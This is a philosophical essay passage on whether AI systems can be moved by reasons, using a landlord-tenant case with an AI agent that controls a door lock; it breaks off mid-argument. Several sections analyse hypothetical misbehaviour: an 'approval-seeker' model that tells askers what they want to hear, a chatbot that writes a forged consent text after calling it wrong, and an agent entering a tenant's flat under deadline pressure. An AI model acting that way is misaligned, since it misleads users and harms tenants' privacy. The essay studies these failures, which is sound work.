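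Fischer and Ravizza hold that an agent can be responsible without having been able to do otherwise. *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025) suggests that current AI systems probably lack the two-way powers that humans have, and compares a one-way power to the fragility of a glass, which breaks whenever something strikes it. If Fischer and Ravizza are right, lacking two-way powers would not prevent a system from responding to reasons.

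They divide responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons one recognises. A smoker who accepts every medical argument and lights another cigarette is receptive but fails to react. Responsiveness also comes in three grades:

- **Strong:** whenever there was sufficient reason to do otherwise, the mechanism would lead the agent to recognise that reason and act on it.
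- **Weak:** in at least one possible situation where there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the mechanism leads the agent to do otherwise for that reason.
- **Moderate:** the agent recognises reasons in a regular and intelligible pattern, which includes moral reasons, and would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation.

The strong grade is too strict a condition for responsibility, because it would excuse anyone who gives in to temptation. The weak grade is too lenient, because a landlord who would stay out at his tenant's request on a Tuesday, but on no other day, would meet it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require the moderate grade, which sets a much higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. They argue that a mechanism able to react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Alfred Mele's counterexample is a man with agoraphobia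 who would leave his house if it were on fire, but not for his daughter's wedding next door. He knows he has good reason to attend, but it is doubtful that he can.

Being responsible for an action differs slightly from being moved by a reason. A landlord who knows he should stay out of his tenant's home, but goes in through weakness of will, may have a moderately responsive mechanism, which is why she can blame him. But her privacy did not determine what he did. Functionalists need the method for testing responsiveness more than the threshold for responsibility. They hold the mechanism fixed, vary the reasons, and see what changes.

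### Dependence as a difference

Let V be a verdict, such as "No, you can't enter", and let C be a consideration, such as the tenant's not having agreed to the visit. The dependence of V on C is

D = P(V if C holds) − P(V if C does not hold).

Here "if" means that someone changes whether C holds and leaves everything else the same. Comparing messages from landlords with and without permission would not be enough, because those with permission may also write in a more relaxed tone. D lies between −1 and 1, and is zero when the consideration makes no difference to how likely the verdict is.

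For the reason-tracker, D is large when C is the fact that the tenant has not agreed, and close to zero when C is the use of the phrase "without notice" rather than a synonym. For the cue-follower, D is close to zero in the first case and large in the second. For the approval-seeker, D is close to zero in both cases and large only when C is the asker's apparent hope that the answer will be no.

A small value of D doesn't always mean that a consideration carries no weight. If a pipe has burst, the reason-tracker will recommend that the landlord go in whether or not the tenant has agreed. Her privacy still counts against entering, but it can't change the verdict. It might affect the rest of the answer, for instance by making the system more likely to suggest that he ring her first. To measure a consideration's weight, we have to vary it in cases where other considerations don't already decide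 the verdict.

A large value can be ambiguous too. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a hiring system that would have recommended an applicant, April, if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The system might treat the bribe as a reason against hiring her. Or it might treat the bribe as what they call a disabler, which cancels the reason her Yale education would otherwise provide for hiring her. The change in the verdict could be the same either way.

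The landlord's case has the same ambiguity. A text from the tenant inviting him in might be a reason to enter, or it might only cancel the reason to stay out. We can tell these apart by varying whether the tap drips. If the invitation is itself a reason to enter, it should favour a visit even when nothing needs repair. If it only removes an objection, a system that weighs it correctly should not favour a visit when nothing needs repair. Many such comparisons, taken together, are therefore needed to show how a system treats a consideration.

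The same formula can separate receptivity from reactivity if the system can act as well as give advice. Suppose a letting company allows the reason-tracker to operate an electronic lock. One value of D describes how much the tenant's refusal affects what the system writes about entering, and another describes how much it affects whether the system opens the door. The first value could be high while the second is zero.

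### Are current models weakly responsive?

Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models are already weakly reasons-responsive. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these aims often conflict. She compares this to the position of someone whose friend has written a mediocre novel, and who can't be both an absolutely honest critic and a helpful friend. She argues that no fixed rule settles such cases, so a model has to work out what counts as honest or harmful in each one. Her argument doesn't depend on a chatbot being able to act before someone writes to it. Animals had to be able to initiate action before they could reason, but she regards this as an accident of evolution, and language models can reason without being able to initiate action.

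Sekatskaya then asks why a system that can respond to its users' reasons should not respond to its own. This is the weakest step, because the two might differ in an obvious way. A salesman can keep track of everything that matters to a customer without caring about any of it himself, as the approval-seeker does with landlords.

Weak responsiveness is also too easy to achieve. Suppose the tenant has invited the landlord in, and he mentions this without writing "without notice". There is now sufficient reason to say yes, and the cue-follower says yes. Weak responsiveness seems to require only one such situation. Fischer and Ravizza's definition does require the agent to act *for that reason*, and one could object that the cue-follower doesn't. But the functionalist can't rely on this requirement, because acting for a reason is what the functionalist hoped to explain.

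Requiring a regular pattern works better. The cue-follower's answers to many different messages fit no intelligible view of what tenants care about. The approval-seeker's answers form an intelligible pattern, but it concerns what pleases the asker, and Fischer and Ravizza also require receptivity to moral reasons. A functionalist should therefore claim that the reason-tracker is at least regularly receptive to reasons. Sekatskaya's examples make this plausible for current models but don't establish it, because a model could handle a few conflicts well and still respond erratically elsewhere.

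We still have to decide what counts as the mechanism. Fischer and Ravizza give no general rule for this and rely on intuition about when two processes are of the same kind. If the mechanism is the whole network, a model that usually tracks tenants' interests will count as responsive even in a conversation where a stray phrase determined its answer. If the mechanism is the particular computation behind that answer, the model's record in other conversations may be misleading.

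### Explaining a system by its own reasons

Baum and colleagues discuss software that recommends decisions to people. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, thinks April is among the top three applicants, but the software leaves her out. Unless he learns what the recommendation was based on, he can't sensibly decide whether to trust it or himself. Baum and colleagues propose telling him the software's motivating reasons. They adopt a "functional picture" of these, on which a system can treat a consideration as favouring an output without being aware of it. Its motivating reasons are the information that plays a certain role in determining the output. Their definition of reasoning is equally modest: a disposition to reach certain conclusions given certain premises.

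They see several obstacles to finding these reasons. A network may have no decision process of the relevant kind, or its process may be hidden in the activity of many units or too complex for people to grasp. They propose building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases, and using its reasons to explain the original. They say that even if the original does no reasoning at all, people can still produce good enough explanations by interpreting its behaviour from outside. Such explanations might help Herbert, but this concession weakens the claim that the explanations report the system's own reasons.

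Three of the paper's four authors have since defended a firmer position. At Utrecht University's 2026 workshop *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents*, Schmidt presented joint work with Baum and Speith. They argue that explaining an output by the system's own practical reasons can sometimes describe what actually drives it, rather than being a convenient fiction. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, has as its opening premise that people rely on AI because it performs well.

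The 2022 paper suggests why that premise might matter. A system that gives good recommendations across a wide range of situations is unlikely to be doing so by luck, and the best explanation may be that it responds to the facts that favour those recommendations. But working well can't be sufficient by itself, since a pocket calculator works extremely well and hardly anyone would explain its answers by citing its reasons. The cue-follower would also work well in a town where every landlord who lacked permission used the same phrase.

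### Graff's case against reason explanations

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues directly against Baum and colleagues. Theories of what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons fall into two main families, and Graff denies that either applies to black-box models, whose workings people cannot follow.

According to causal and dispositional theories, of which Davidson's is the best known, a reason explanation identifies the states that produced the action. A model has internal states that produce its outputs. But a motivating reason also involves a normative attitude, since the agent takes the consideration to favour her action. Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude. A smoke alarm's ringing, for example, depends reliably on smoke, but the alarm does not take smoke to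 be a reason for ringing. The functional picture leaves this attitude out of its definition of a motivating reason, so Graff could fairly object that it defines something else.

Functionalists can answer that the attitude has a causal role of its own, and that the smoke alarm fills almost none of that role. A system that took the tenant's privacy as a reason would also object to a hotel manager's walking in on a guest, suggest texting the tenant, and advise an apology after an emergency visit. If some state of a language model did all this, anyone who demanded something further to ground the attitude would be assuming that functionalism is false. But functionalists must show that a system fills a large part of the role, and the dependence of one output on one input is not enough. Graff's objection is therefore much stronger against software that only ranks job applicants than against a system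 that can discuss and apply a consideration in many settings.

According to interpretative theories, a reason explanation shows the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. If we hear that the landlord stayed out because it was Tuesday, we don't understand his reason until someone can tell us what he sees in Tuesdays. Graff concludes that anyone who offers a reason explanation must be able to answer such questions accurately, and that the decision-maker must have recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions. A method can show that an applicant's postcode affected her ranking, but it can't identify any concern or belief that made the postcode seem relevant. Graff warns that talk of reasons would create false expectations and could lead people to rely on such systems too much.

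A language model can at least offer an answer when asked why privacy matters, but it could probably also give a plausible answer about why Tuesdays matter. Graff requires the answers to be accurate, so the interpretative objection stands unless a model's explanations are true of the model. The demand for recognisable concerns also raises the problem of instability again, because a concern that disappears when the question is reworded is hard to recognise as anyone's.

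Graff's doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), goes further. It defends a view, inspired by Wittgenstein, that AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share our "form of life", so even a perfect reason-tracker would have none. Graff separately considers whether a system without moral reasons could still be "functionally moral", meaning that it responds to the morally important features of a situation. Graff thinks this is feasible in limited domains but would not trust it more widely, arguing that AI systems lack the skill of seeing what matters and that nobody can write this skill down as rules. But neural networks learn mostly from examples, so the lack of written rules is a poor reason to doubt them. Experiments are needed to find out how reliably they recognise morally important features in unfamiliar situations.

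Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, describes a part of the causal role that is easy to miss. People who give reasons for a decision often then regulate their conduct to fit what they said. A landlord who tells his tenant that he stayed out to protect her privacy has made it harder for himself to walk in next month. Peters argues that AI explanation systems lack this self-regulation. A language model differs a little from those systems because its own earlier sentences are part of the input to what it writes next. The justification it gave the landlord may therefore influence its later answers to him, but that influence usually doesn't carry over to its conversation with the next landlord.

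### What it would mean for a model to own its mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza require the mechanism to be the agent's own because of cases of manipulation. A neurosurgeon might secretly implant in someone a new decision-making mechanism that responds to reasons perfectly well, and it would seem unfair to blame the patient for acting on it. On their account, an agent comes to own a mechanism by taking responsibility for acting on it, usually while growing up. She must see that her choices affect the world, accept that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them, and base this view of herself appropriately on her evidence.

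The surgeon interferes with someone who already has a character, whereas before training there is no one to interfere with. Developers do choose a model's dispositions without its agreement, but parents also shape their children's values before the children can consent. Altering a finished model, for instance by retraining the reason-tracker to side with landlords, is closer to the surgery.

Sekatskaya holds a similar view. She counts a change in an agent as free if it comes from within and fits the agent's "personality frame", which consists of its reasoning capacities, stable preferences and higher-order goals. She counts an overwrite by developers as manipulation. She expects future systems to meet this standard and places current language models in the middle of a spectrum of agency. Her criterion applies to changes in an existing character, so it does not explain how the character that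 training first produces becomes the model's own.

Fischer and Ravizza's conditions do apply to a first character, but they are hard to test in a language model. A model can write that its advice has consequences and that people may fairly blame it, but this is poor evidence of what the model accepts, because its developers could as easily have trained it to write the opposite. The requirement about evidence is more useful. A model does not meet it if it would describe itself this way whatever the facts were, and would come closer if its self-description changed when it read a record of its past advice and the results.

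A functionalist could accept that the reason-tracker fails these conditions and still argue that the tenant's privacy moves it. The surgeon's patient also acts for reasons, and our only doubt is whether it is fair to hold him responsible.

It is also hard to say who the owner would be. If each conversation produces a separate agent, as Goldstein and Levinstein suggest, the agent that advised the landlord had no history before that conversation in which to take responsibility, and it will no longer exist when the tenant complains. Sekatskaya also thinks the best candidate for a subject in current models is the instance within a single chat. The trained network lasts longer, but it can produce many characters besides the one that gave the advice. Its weights also stay fixed while people use it, so the tenant's complaint will change it only if the developers retrain it.

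## Cases where tracking a reason may not be being moved by it

If being moved by a reason were just tracking it, any system that tracked the tenant's privacy perfectly would be moved by it. Philosophers have imagined systems and people that seem to track a reason perfectly without being moved by it, and also someone who is moved by a reason he would never give. Functionalists can answer most of these cases, but they usually have to add something to their claim.

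### A table of stored answers

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses using only stored conversations. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and a huge team of programmers collects all those in which the second speaker's remarks make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

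If the programmers are sensible, this machine tracks reasons as well as they do. When the landlord adds that the tenant has texted him to let himself in, the input matches different stored conversations, and the answer becomes yes. When he writes "unannounced" instead of "without notice", the answer stays the same. Yet Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to Jones, who appears to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters but only copies each one's moves onto the other's board. It is just as hard to believe that the tenant's privacy moves the machine, because the programmers considered her privacy when they chose the line, and the machine only looked it up.

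One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words. A conversation of a hundred such sentences could then go in (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter, because a definition of intelligence has to be right about every logically possible machine. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block designed the example so that the machine's actual and possible replies match those of an intelligent person, so this objection works only if there is a difference in behaviour that he overlooked.

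A better functionalist answer is that the machine lacks the right internal states. A person who takes privacy as a reason has some lasting state that leads her to refuse the landlord, object to the letting agent and suggest a text message. The machine has a separate entry for each of these conversations and nothing that connects them. This answer works, but it means that even a complete pattern of verdicts is not enough. Block says that anyone who adds a condition on inner processing has conceded his point.

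The concession hardly counts against language models. Block excludes one kind of processing and does not require a system to work as humans do. He thinks it would be chauvinistic to deny that Martians are intelligent merely because their psychology differed from ours. He also thinks that if a machine can learn and solve problems, its intelligence belongs to it and not to its programmers, just as our intelligence is ours even though our parents helped produce it.

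A language model with a trillion weights cannot store 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations. The realistic worry is that it combines some stored conversations with a bag of tricks, a possibility Block also describes. The tricks he has in mind come from Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by searching for keywords. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. The program was a cue-follower, and a language model could behave like one whenever a question closely resembles its training text, as the landlord's question probably does.

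### The approval-seeker among considerate readers

So far the approval-seeker has been easy to detect, because it would give an impatient landlord a different answer. Suppose instead that a tenants' charity runs it, and that its users approve of an answer exactly when it respects the tenant's interest. Its verdicts will then follow her interest as closely as the reason-tracker's do.

In *Moral Worth* (2002), Arpaly discusses a human version of this case. She places Kant's merchant in a world where an invisible hand ensures that pursuing profit reliably leads to right actions. Even there, she thinks, it is an accident that he acts well. Someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal is reading a fine novel, but did not choose it for its quality. Similarly, what attracts the merchant to fair prices has nothing to do with what makes them fair. In Arpaly's view, a person deserves moral praise for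 a right action only if she did it for the reasons that make it right.

A functionalist can accept this, because the approval-seeker's verdict depends on the tenant's interest only by way of the reader's approval. Let A be what the reader would approve of. We can measure the dependence of the verdict V on the consideration C while holding A fixed at some value a:

Dₐ = P(V if C holds and A = a) − P(V if C does not hold and A = a).

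Suppose the charity's system answers "No" 95% of the time when the tenant has not agreed and 5% of the time when she has. The ordinary measure of dependence, D, is then 0.9. Now suppose the reader makes clear that he wants a yes whatever the tenant thinks. If the system then answers "No" 5% of the time in both cases, Dₐ is zero. Dₐ would still be about 0.9 for the reason-tracker. No such reader ever writes to the charity, but the question is what the system would do if one did, and an experimenter can easily write his message.

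Using human approval to train a model does not by itself make the model an approval-seeker. A child who learns to share her toys through praise may later share them when no one is there to praise her. Training a system to want to do what is right would not ensure that it is moved by the reasons that make an act right, either. Arpaly imagines an extremist, Ron, who thinks that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, and refrains only because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His desire to be moral is sincere, but the feature that moves him is morally irrelevant. A system might likewise aim to be ethical but think that being ethical means avoiding the phrase "without notice".

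### The right cause by the wrong route

A consideration can also cause the right verdict without any proxy and still not be the reason for it. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man on his rope and knows that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. The climber's desire and belief caused the man's fall, but the climber didn't drop him for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

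Something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose a developer limits the length of the chain of thought and has the program send "No" whenever the model reaches the limit. If the tenant has agreed, the model soon finishes and answers yes. If she hasn't, it goes back and forth between her privacy and the dripping tap until it reaches the limit. So her not having agreed causes the "No" by making the model reason about her privacy. But the landlord gets this answer only because the question was difficult, and he would have got it even if the model had been about to say yes.

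A functionalist can detect this by reversing the question, because a verdict that depends on what a consideration favours should change with the question. If the landlord asks whether he should wait until the tenant agrees, her privacy favours "Yes", but a model that runs out of space still outputs "No".

Reversing the question won't help if the accident happens only once. Suppose the reason-tracker almost never reaches the limit but does so with this landlord. Its answers to other messages will depend on the relevant reasons as they should, but her privacy did not move it to give this answer. We can detect the accident only by examining how the reason-tracker produced this answer. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, notes that the standard theory of action requires "the right kind of causal connection" and adds that the kind doesn't matter for her purposes. Functionalists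 can't set aside the question of which kind is right so easily, because they claim to explain what acting for a reason is. Lord's suggestion that the action must manifest a competence is promising, but it raises a similar question about what manifesting a competence requires.

### The amoralist

An amoralist correctly judges what morality requires but is not moved to do it. Some philosophers doubt that amoralists are possible, because they think anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong has some motivation to avoid it. On their view, a supposed amoralist is only repeating what other people call wrong. The mimicry objection is a similar claim about language models.

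Arpaly describes Mary, who knows that she promised to return a friend's book and that her friend will be upset without it. But it is freezing outside and she would like to finish her novel, so she doesn't go to the post office. She cares enough to feel guilty but not enough to go. Other people fail to act because they don't notice the moral problem. Arpaly admits that the two failings are hard to tell apart. Someone may not know, for example, whether their spouse doesn't see the dust or doesn't mind it.

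It is unclear what being unmoved by a reason would mean for a chatbot that can only answer. Sekatskaya may be right that a system can respond to reasons without being able to initiate action, but one that never has an opportunity to act is more like someone who is paralysed than like an amoralist. We can ask whether the tenant's privacy moves the chatbot to a judgement, but it could never enter her flat, so we can't ask whether her privacy moves it to stay out.

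But even a chatbot does more than give verdicts. The landlord might ask it to forge a text message in which the tenant agrees to the visit. If the chatbot explains why the forgery would be wrong and then writes it anyway, it has acted against its own judgment. Agents that use tools, like the one operating the electronic lock, have many more opportunities to act against their judgments.

There is some evidence that models' justifications can diverge from their choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) presented 13 language models with moral dilemmas and classified their answers by stage of moral development. All the models' justifications clustered in the two highest stages, whereas human adults mostly reason at the fourth, which is concerned with law and social order. Some models also gave high-stage justifications for low-stage choices. This pattern resembles the amoralist's. It is weak evidence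 that current models are amoralists, though, because a choice given in answer to a dilemma is still only text, and a high-stage justification may not express a judgement the model has made.

Functionalists can deny that a consideration moves the amoralist because, on their view, taking something as a reason includes being disposed to act on it, and the amoralist lacks that disposition. The case is a problem only for those who test verdicts alone. It also raises the question of how strong the disposition has to be. Arpaly compares a person who helps others even in deep depression, one who helps when nothing is troubling her, and one who donates on a whim because her credit card is within reach of the bed. She thinks all three act for moral reasons but differ in how much they care. On this view, a model that gives in when a user insists may still have given some weight to the tenant's privacy.

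Two of the signs Arpaly suggests for how much someone cares apply readily to a language model. One is how much it takes to stop the agent from acting on a consideration, and the other is how readily the agent notices it, as a bird-lover notices birds. If an agent drawing up a repair schedule noticed that the plumber would come while the tenant was at work and that no one had asked her about it, that would suggest more concern for her privacy than a good answer to a question that already mentions it.

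### Huckleberry Finn and the reason he could not state

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes this is stealing from Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and he looks for an excuse but finds none. He resolves to turn Jim in, but when the chance comes he can't do it. He concludes that he is weak-willed and might as well remain a bad boy.

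Jonathan Bennett thought Huck was reluctant to betray Jim merely because he was soft-hearted, and so did the right thing by accident. On Arpaly's reading, Huck keeps seeing evidence as they travel that Jim is a person like himself, with the same language, superstitions and gaps in his knowledge. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which is unthinkable by the standards of his society. Huck never concludes that Jim is a person like him, but what he has seen makes him unable to betray Jim. Arpaly therefore thinks he acts for a moral reason, Jim's being a person, without knowing that it is a reason or that he is acting on it. She compares him to a student who preaches selfishness from a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* and then loses sleep helping his classmates.

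If she is right, Huck is the opposite of the mimic in the mimicry objection, who gives a reason without being moved by it. Huck is moved by a reason that he can't give and would argue against. A language model could likewise refuse the landlord because of the tenant's privacy and then cite a company policy. The quality of a model's explanation therefore doesn't show whether it had a good reason. The example of Huck also counts against Schlosser's account, which requires an agent to be aware of a consideration's effect and disposed to offer it as a reason.

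A functionalist can treat the disagreement with Bennett as one about what Huck would have done in other circumstances. If Huck were responding only to Jim's pitiable situation, he would have been just as reluctant to hand over a trapped animal, and might have betrayed Jim if Jim had been cheerful and not distressed. If he were responding to Jim as a person, Jim's mood would have made little difference. Arpaly agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if the cause were a primitive reflex like our fondness for animals with big eyes. Critics also dispute that Huck's case is one of weak will with a good result. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* (2024) argues that it is a case of moral incapacity, meaning that Huck cannot bring himself to betray Jim. Whichever reading is correct, Huck's stated principles are a poor guide to what moves him.

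### Does being moved require consciousness?

None of these cases depends on what the agent feels, but some philosophers think a system without consciousness can't be moved by reasons, however well it tracks them. Semler argues against this view, but only with regard to phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like to whoever has it. She accepts that a moral agent needs access consciousness, which means only that the content of a mental state is available to other processes such as memory and reasoning. That may be all the awareness Schlosser's conditions require.

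Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. Suppose Aleks can get home quickly by a path on which he would injure a bystander, or more slowly by a safe one. He has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against taking the quick path, and be able to choose differently if the reasons were different. Semler argues that none of this requires feeling. We can recognise a violation of rights from a written description without any particular experience, and we can reason our way to a decision when we feel nothing or our feelings favour the wrong choice.

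Carissa Véliz, whom Semler quotes, objects that a moral agent must "feel the pull" of its reasons. Semler replies that humans often make decisions this way, but it doesn't follow that every moral agent must. She also argues that a being without feelings could still want other people to be well off, since most theories define a desire by what it does, not by how it feels. She concedes that something other than feeling would then have to motivate such a being.

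Véliz also has a more modest proposal that is harder to answer. She thinks an agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, even if it hasn't felt every kind of pain. Semler points out that a man can understand the moral significance of what women experience at work, and that we can know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine its suffering. But the people in these examples have all felt something. A being that had never felt anything might learn that people avoid pain and call it bad without grasping why that is a reason not to cause it. Semler acknowledges that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that such a being could exist is partly speculative. She claims only to have shifted the burden of proof.

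This objection is much more convincing about pain than about privacy. If the landlord looks round the flat and the tenant never finds out, he wrongs her without causing her pain, and it is harder to see why someone would need to have felt pain to understand that. On the other side, Semler says that an agent recognises a reason if the information features as a reason when it evaluates its options. Anyone who thinks that nothing can feature as a reason for a being without experience will reject this definition. Experiments on responsiveness can't settle the disagreement, because a being with all our abilities and no experience would pass every test that we pass.

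In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) argues that artificial moral agents are possible in principle, but that existing systems lack mental states and have only minimal moral competence. Goldstein and Levinstein, by contrast, find a strong case that language models represent the world. Semler submitted her thesis in January 2025, so her claims about particular abilities need checking against current agents.

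### The ability to decide against moral reasons

Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, argues that an artificial agent deserves moral praise only if it was free to decide against its moral reasons. He imagines a maintenance robot, MU14, that finds a colleague, Frank, blocking a doorway. The robot believes that it could clear the doorway by using its taser on Frank, but that this would be wrong. It also has a higher-order belief that it should accept this moral belief as a guide to action. Podschwadek calls this acceptance normative endorsement. If MU14 spared Frank only to avoid sanctions, it would behave correctly but deserve no praise.

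He adds that an agent that can endorse moral rules can also withdraw its endorsement. A clever robot might notice that moral rules conflict with one another and leave many situations undecided. It might then improve the rules, or it might stop treating them as binding and become amoral. Engineers could prevent this by making moral reasons override everything else, but the robot would then be good only in the way that a tool such as a sharp knife is good.

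The argument is about praise, and it is less persuasive as a claim about being moved. Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise even though he doesn't endorse the reason that moves him. Podschwadek accepts that people mostly act from habit, but thinks it matters that they could question the rules they learned. Yet some people could never betray a friend, and this hardly shows that friendship doesn't move them. Huck is such a person if his case is one of moral incapacity.

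The comparison with a knife fits a system that would refuse the landlord whatever the tenant wanted, even if she had begged him to come. Such a system isn't moved by her privacy, because it isn't sensitive to her interest, and giving it the power to act wrongly wouldn't change that. The reason-tracker would decide differently if her interest were different, even if it could never decide to ignore that interest. Being moved by a reason seems to require this sensitivity, but not the ability to ignore the reason.

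### What a refined functionalism requires

For some purposes it is enough that a system behaves well. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, proposes ten criteria for using language models in morally important roles, such as running a driverless bus. He assumes that the models have no moral agency, and asks whether their behaviour reliably approximates a human moral agent's and whether they can give people satisfactory explanations. A sufficiently large table of stored answers might meet this standard. A functionalist who says that a reason moves a system has to claim more, namely that:

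1. the verdict or action depends on the consideration itself, even when approval, wording and whatever else usually accompanies it stay fixed;
2. the consideration has this effect by a route that draws on what it favours and how strongly;
3. the same sensitivity extends to cases unlike those from which the system learned;
4. where the system can act, the consideration affects what it does and not only what it says should be done.

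None of these conditions requires the system to state its reason, so Huck can meet them. They don't require feeling either, so someone who agrees with Véliz will think they are insufficient.

Evidence for the first condition has to come from situations that separate things that normally go together, such as a considerate answer and a pleased reader. For the third, researchers need to present the consideration in unfamiliar forms. For example, the landlord might ask about putting a camera in the hallway, or about reading the tenant's post. Arpaly's example of a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years shows why the situations need to vary. He seems devoted to his students, but he may only have a blind work ethic that would make him just as punctual if he managed children in an unsafe fireworks factory, and we could not find out which by watching him teach for longer.

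The second condition is the hardest to test. Researchers can reverse the question, or set the tenant's privacy against a burst pipe, and see whether the influence of privacy changes as it should. These tests show how a system usually works, but to find out what produced a particular answer, researchers have to trace the computation inside the network. The second condition is also the one that excludes Block's machine, because no case would be new to a table that already covered every possible conversation.

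For the fourth, the best evidence would come from an agent that has something to lose by respecting the tenant's privacy. It might have a working key, a repair to finish by five o'clock and no reply from the tenant. If it goes in, her privacy may still have had some influence on its decision, so researchers would have to vary the deadline to see how much time pressure it takes to make the agent enter.

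## What a moral contract requires of its parties

Suppose a letting company puts an AI agent in charge of repairs and of the electronic lock on a tenant's flat. The tenant offers to let plumbers in promptly, even at awkward times, if the agent gives a day's notice before opening her door, except in an emergency. Theories of the moral contract differ on whether the agent can be a party to this agreement or is only a device the company uses to carry out its side, because they disagree about how much a party's reasons matter.

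### A disposition that others can detect

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) requires the least of the parties. Gauthier starts with people who each want to do as well as possible for themselves, and asks which moral constraints they would have reason to accept. The tenant and the company are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it.

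Gauthier argues that always maximising one's own utility is self-defeating when people could benefit from agreements. Darwall (2022) explains that people who follow this policy are likely to do worse, by their own standard, than people who accept a theory requiring them to keep beneficial agreements, because they will often be unable to make such agreements. Gauthier calls the better policy constrained maximisation. According to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009), Gauthier thinks this disposition is rational only under certain conditions, one of which is that other people can recognise it.

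Suppose an agreement is worth 2 to each party if both keep it. If only one keeps it, the one who breaks it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without cooperation, each gets 1. Suppose also that the tenant makes and keeps an agreement only if she thinks the other party will keep it too, and that she trusts a reliable party with probability p and an unreliable one with probability q. The reliable party can then expect 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p, and the unreliable one 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, so the reliable party does better only if p > 2q.

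The agent's assurances alone would leave p and q nearly equal, so the tenant needs better evidence, such as a record of what the agent did when it was running late.

In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise the disposition. This is less of a problem for an artificial agent, because its developers can try to train the disposition into it. But Gauthier's contract is also for mutual advantage, so each party must have something to gain. An agent that is really trying to finish its repairs gains when the tenant gives it prompt access, but if the agent has no ends of its own, the tenant is bargaining with the company instead.

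The parties to Gauthier's contract don't have to care about one another's interests. Kant's merchant could join if honesty were reliably profitable and he had become disposed to keep his word even when honesty wasn't profitable. An agent that kept track of what the agreement required and did it could also join, whether or not the tenant's privacy moved it.

### Justifying oneself to others

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. Everson, in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes a version in which the people who could not reasonably reject the principles must also aim to find such principles. The parties therefore share a concern to live on terms they can justify to one another, which distinguishes Scanlon's contract from a bargain.

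This requires what Scanlon calls judgment-sensitive attitudes. A rational person has such an attitude when she judges that there is sufficient reason for it, and gives it up when she judges that there isn't. Beliefs and intentions are judgment-sensitive, but hunger is not, since it doesn't go away when someone decides it is too early for lunch. Scanlon allows a trustee to object on behalf of a being without these attitudes, but Elmore thinks this is a poor account of what we owe to animals and to human beings who lack them. Their dispute is about who is owed a justification. A being that needs a trustee cannot offer a justification, so it could at most be a beneficiary of the contract.

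Arguing about what the facts support, while leaving the facts themselves alone, tests judgment-sensitivity more directly than changing the facts about the tenant. The landlord might point out that the boiler cupboard opens onto a shared hallway, so inspecting it doesn't intrude on anyone's privacy. The reason-tracker should accept this argument but reject an equally forceful, bad argument that the bedroom is no different. The approval-seeker would give in to either argument if the landlord seemed keen enough.

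Even so, tracking the tenant's interest differs from tracking what she could reasonably reject. It may be in her interest to refuse every gas inspection, but her neighbours could reasonably reject a principle that allowed her to. A party to Scanlon's contract would have to weigh their objections against hers, and to care whether its own conduct was justified in light of both.

Scanlon thinks that when a rational person judges that she has compelling reason to do something, the judgement is normally enough to explain her intention to do it, so he doesn't treat this concern as a feeling that must be added to the judgement. A functionalist can therefore say that an agent with this concern would look for a justification before opening the door, change its plan if it found none, and take any later complaint from the tenant as a reason to reconsider. The reason-tracker might do all this, but its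 sensitivity to her privacy isn't enough to show that it would.

### Acting from principles of justice

Rawls requires the parties to have two capacities, which he calls the moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand and apply principles of justice and to act from them, "and not merely in accordance with" them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) explains why a party needs both. The first enables her to offer justifications to others. Without the second, she would have no ends that others could help or hinder, so they would have nothing to justify to her.

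Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a system with no experiences at all could have both powers. Understanding and applying principles seem to be cognitive abilities, so the main obstacle is acting *from* them. Their argument runs as follows:

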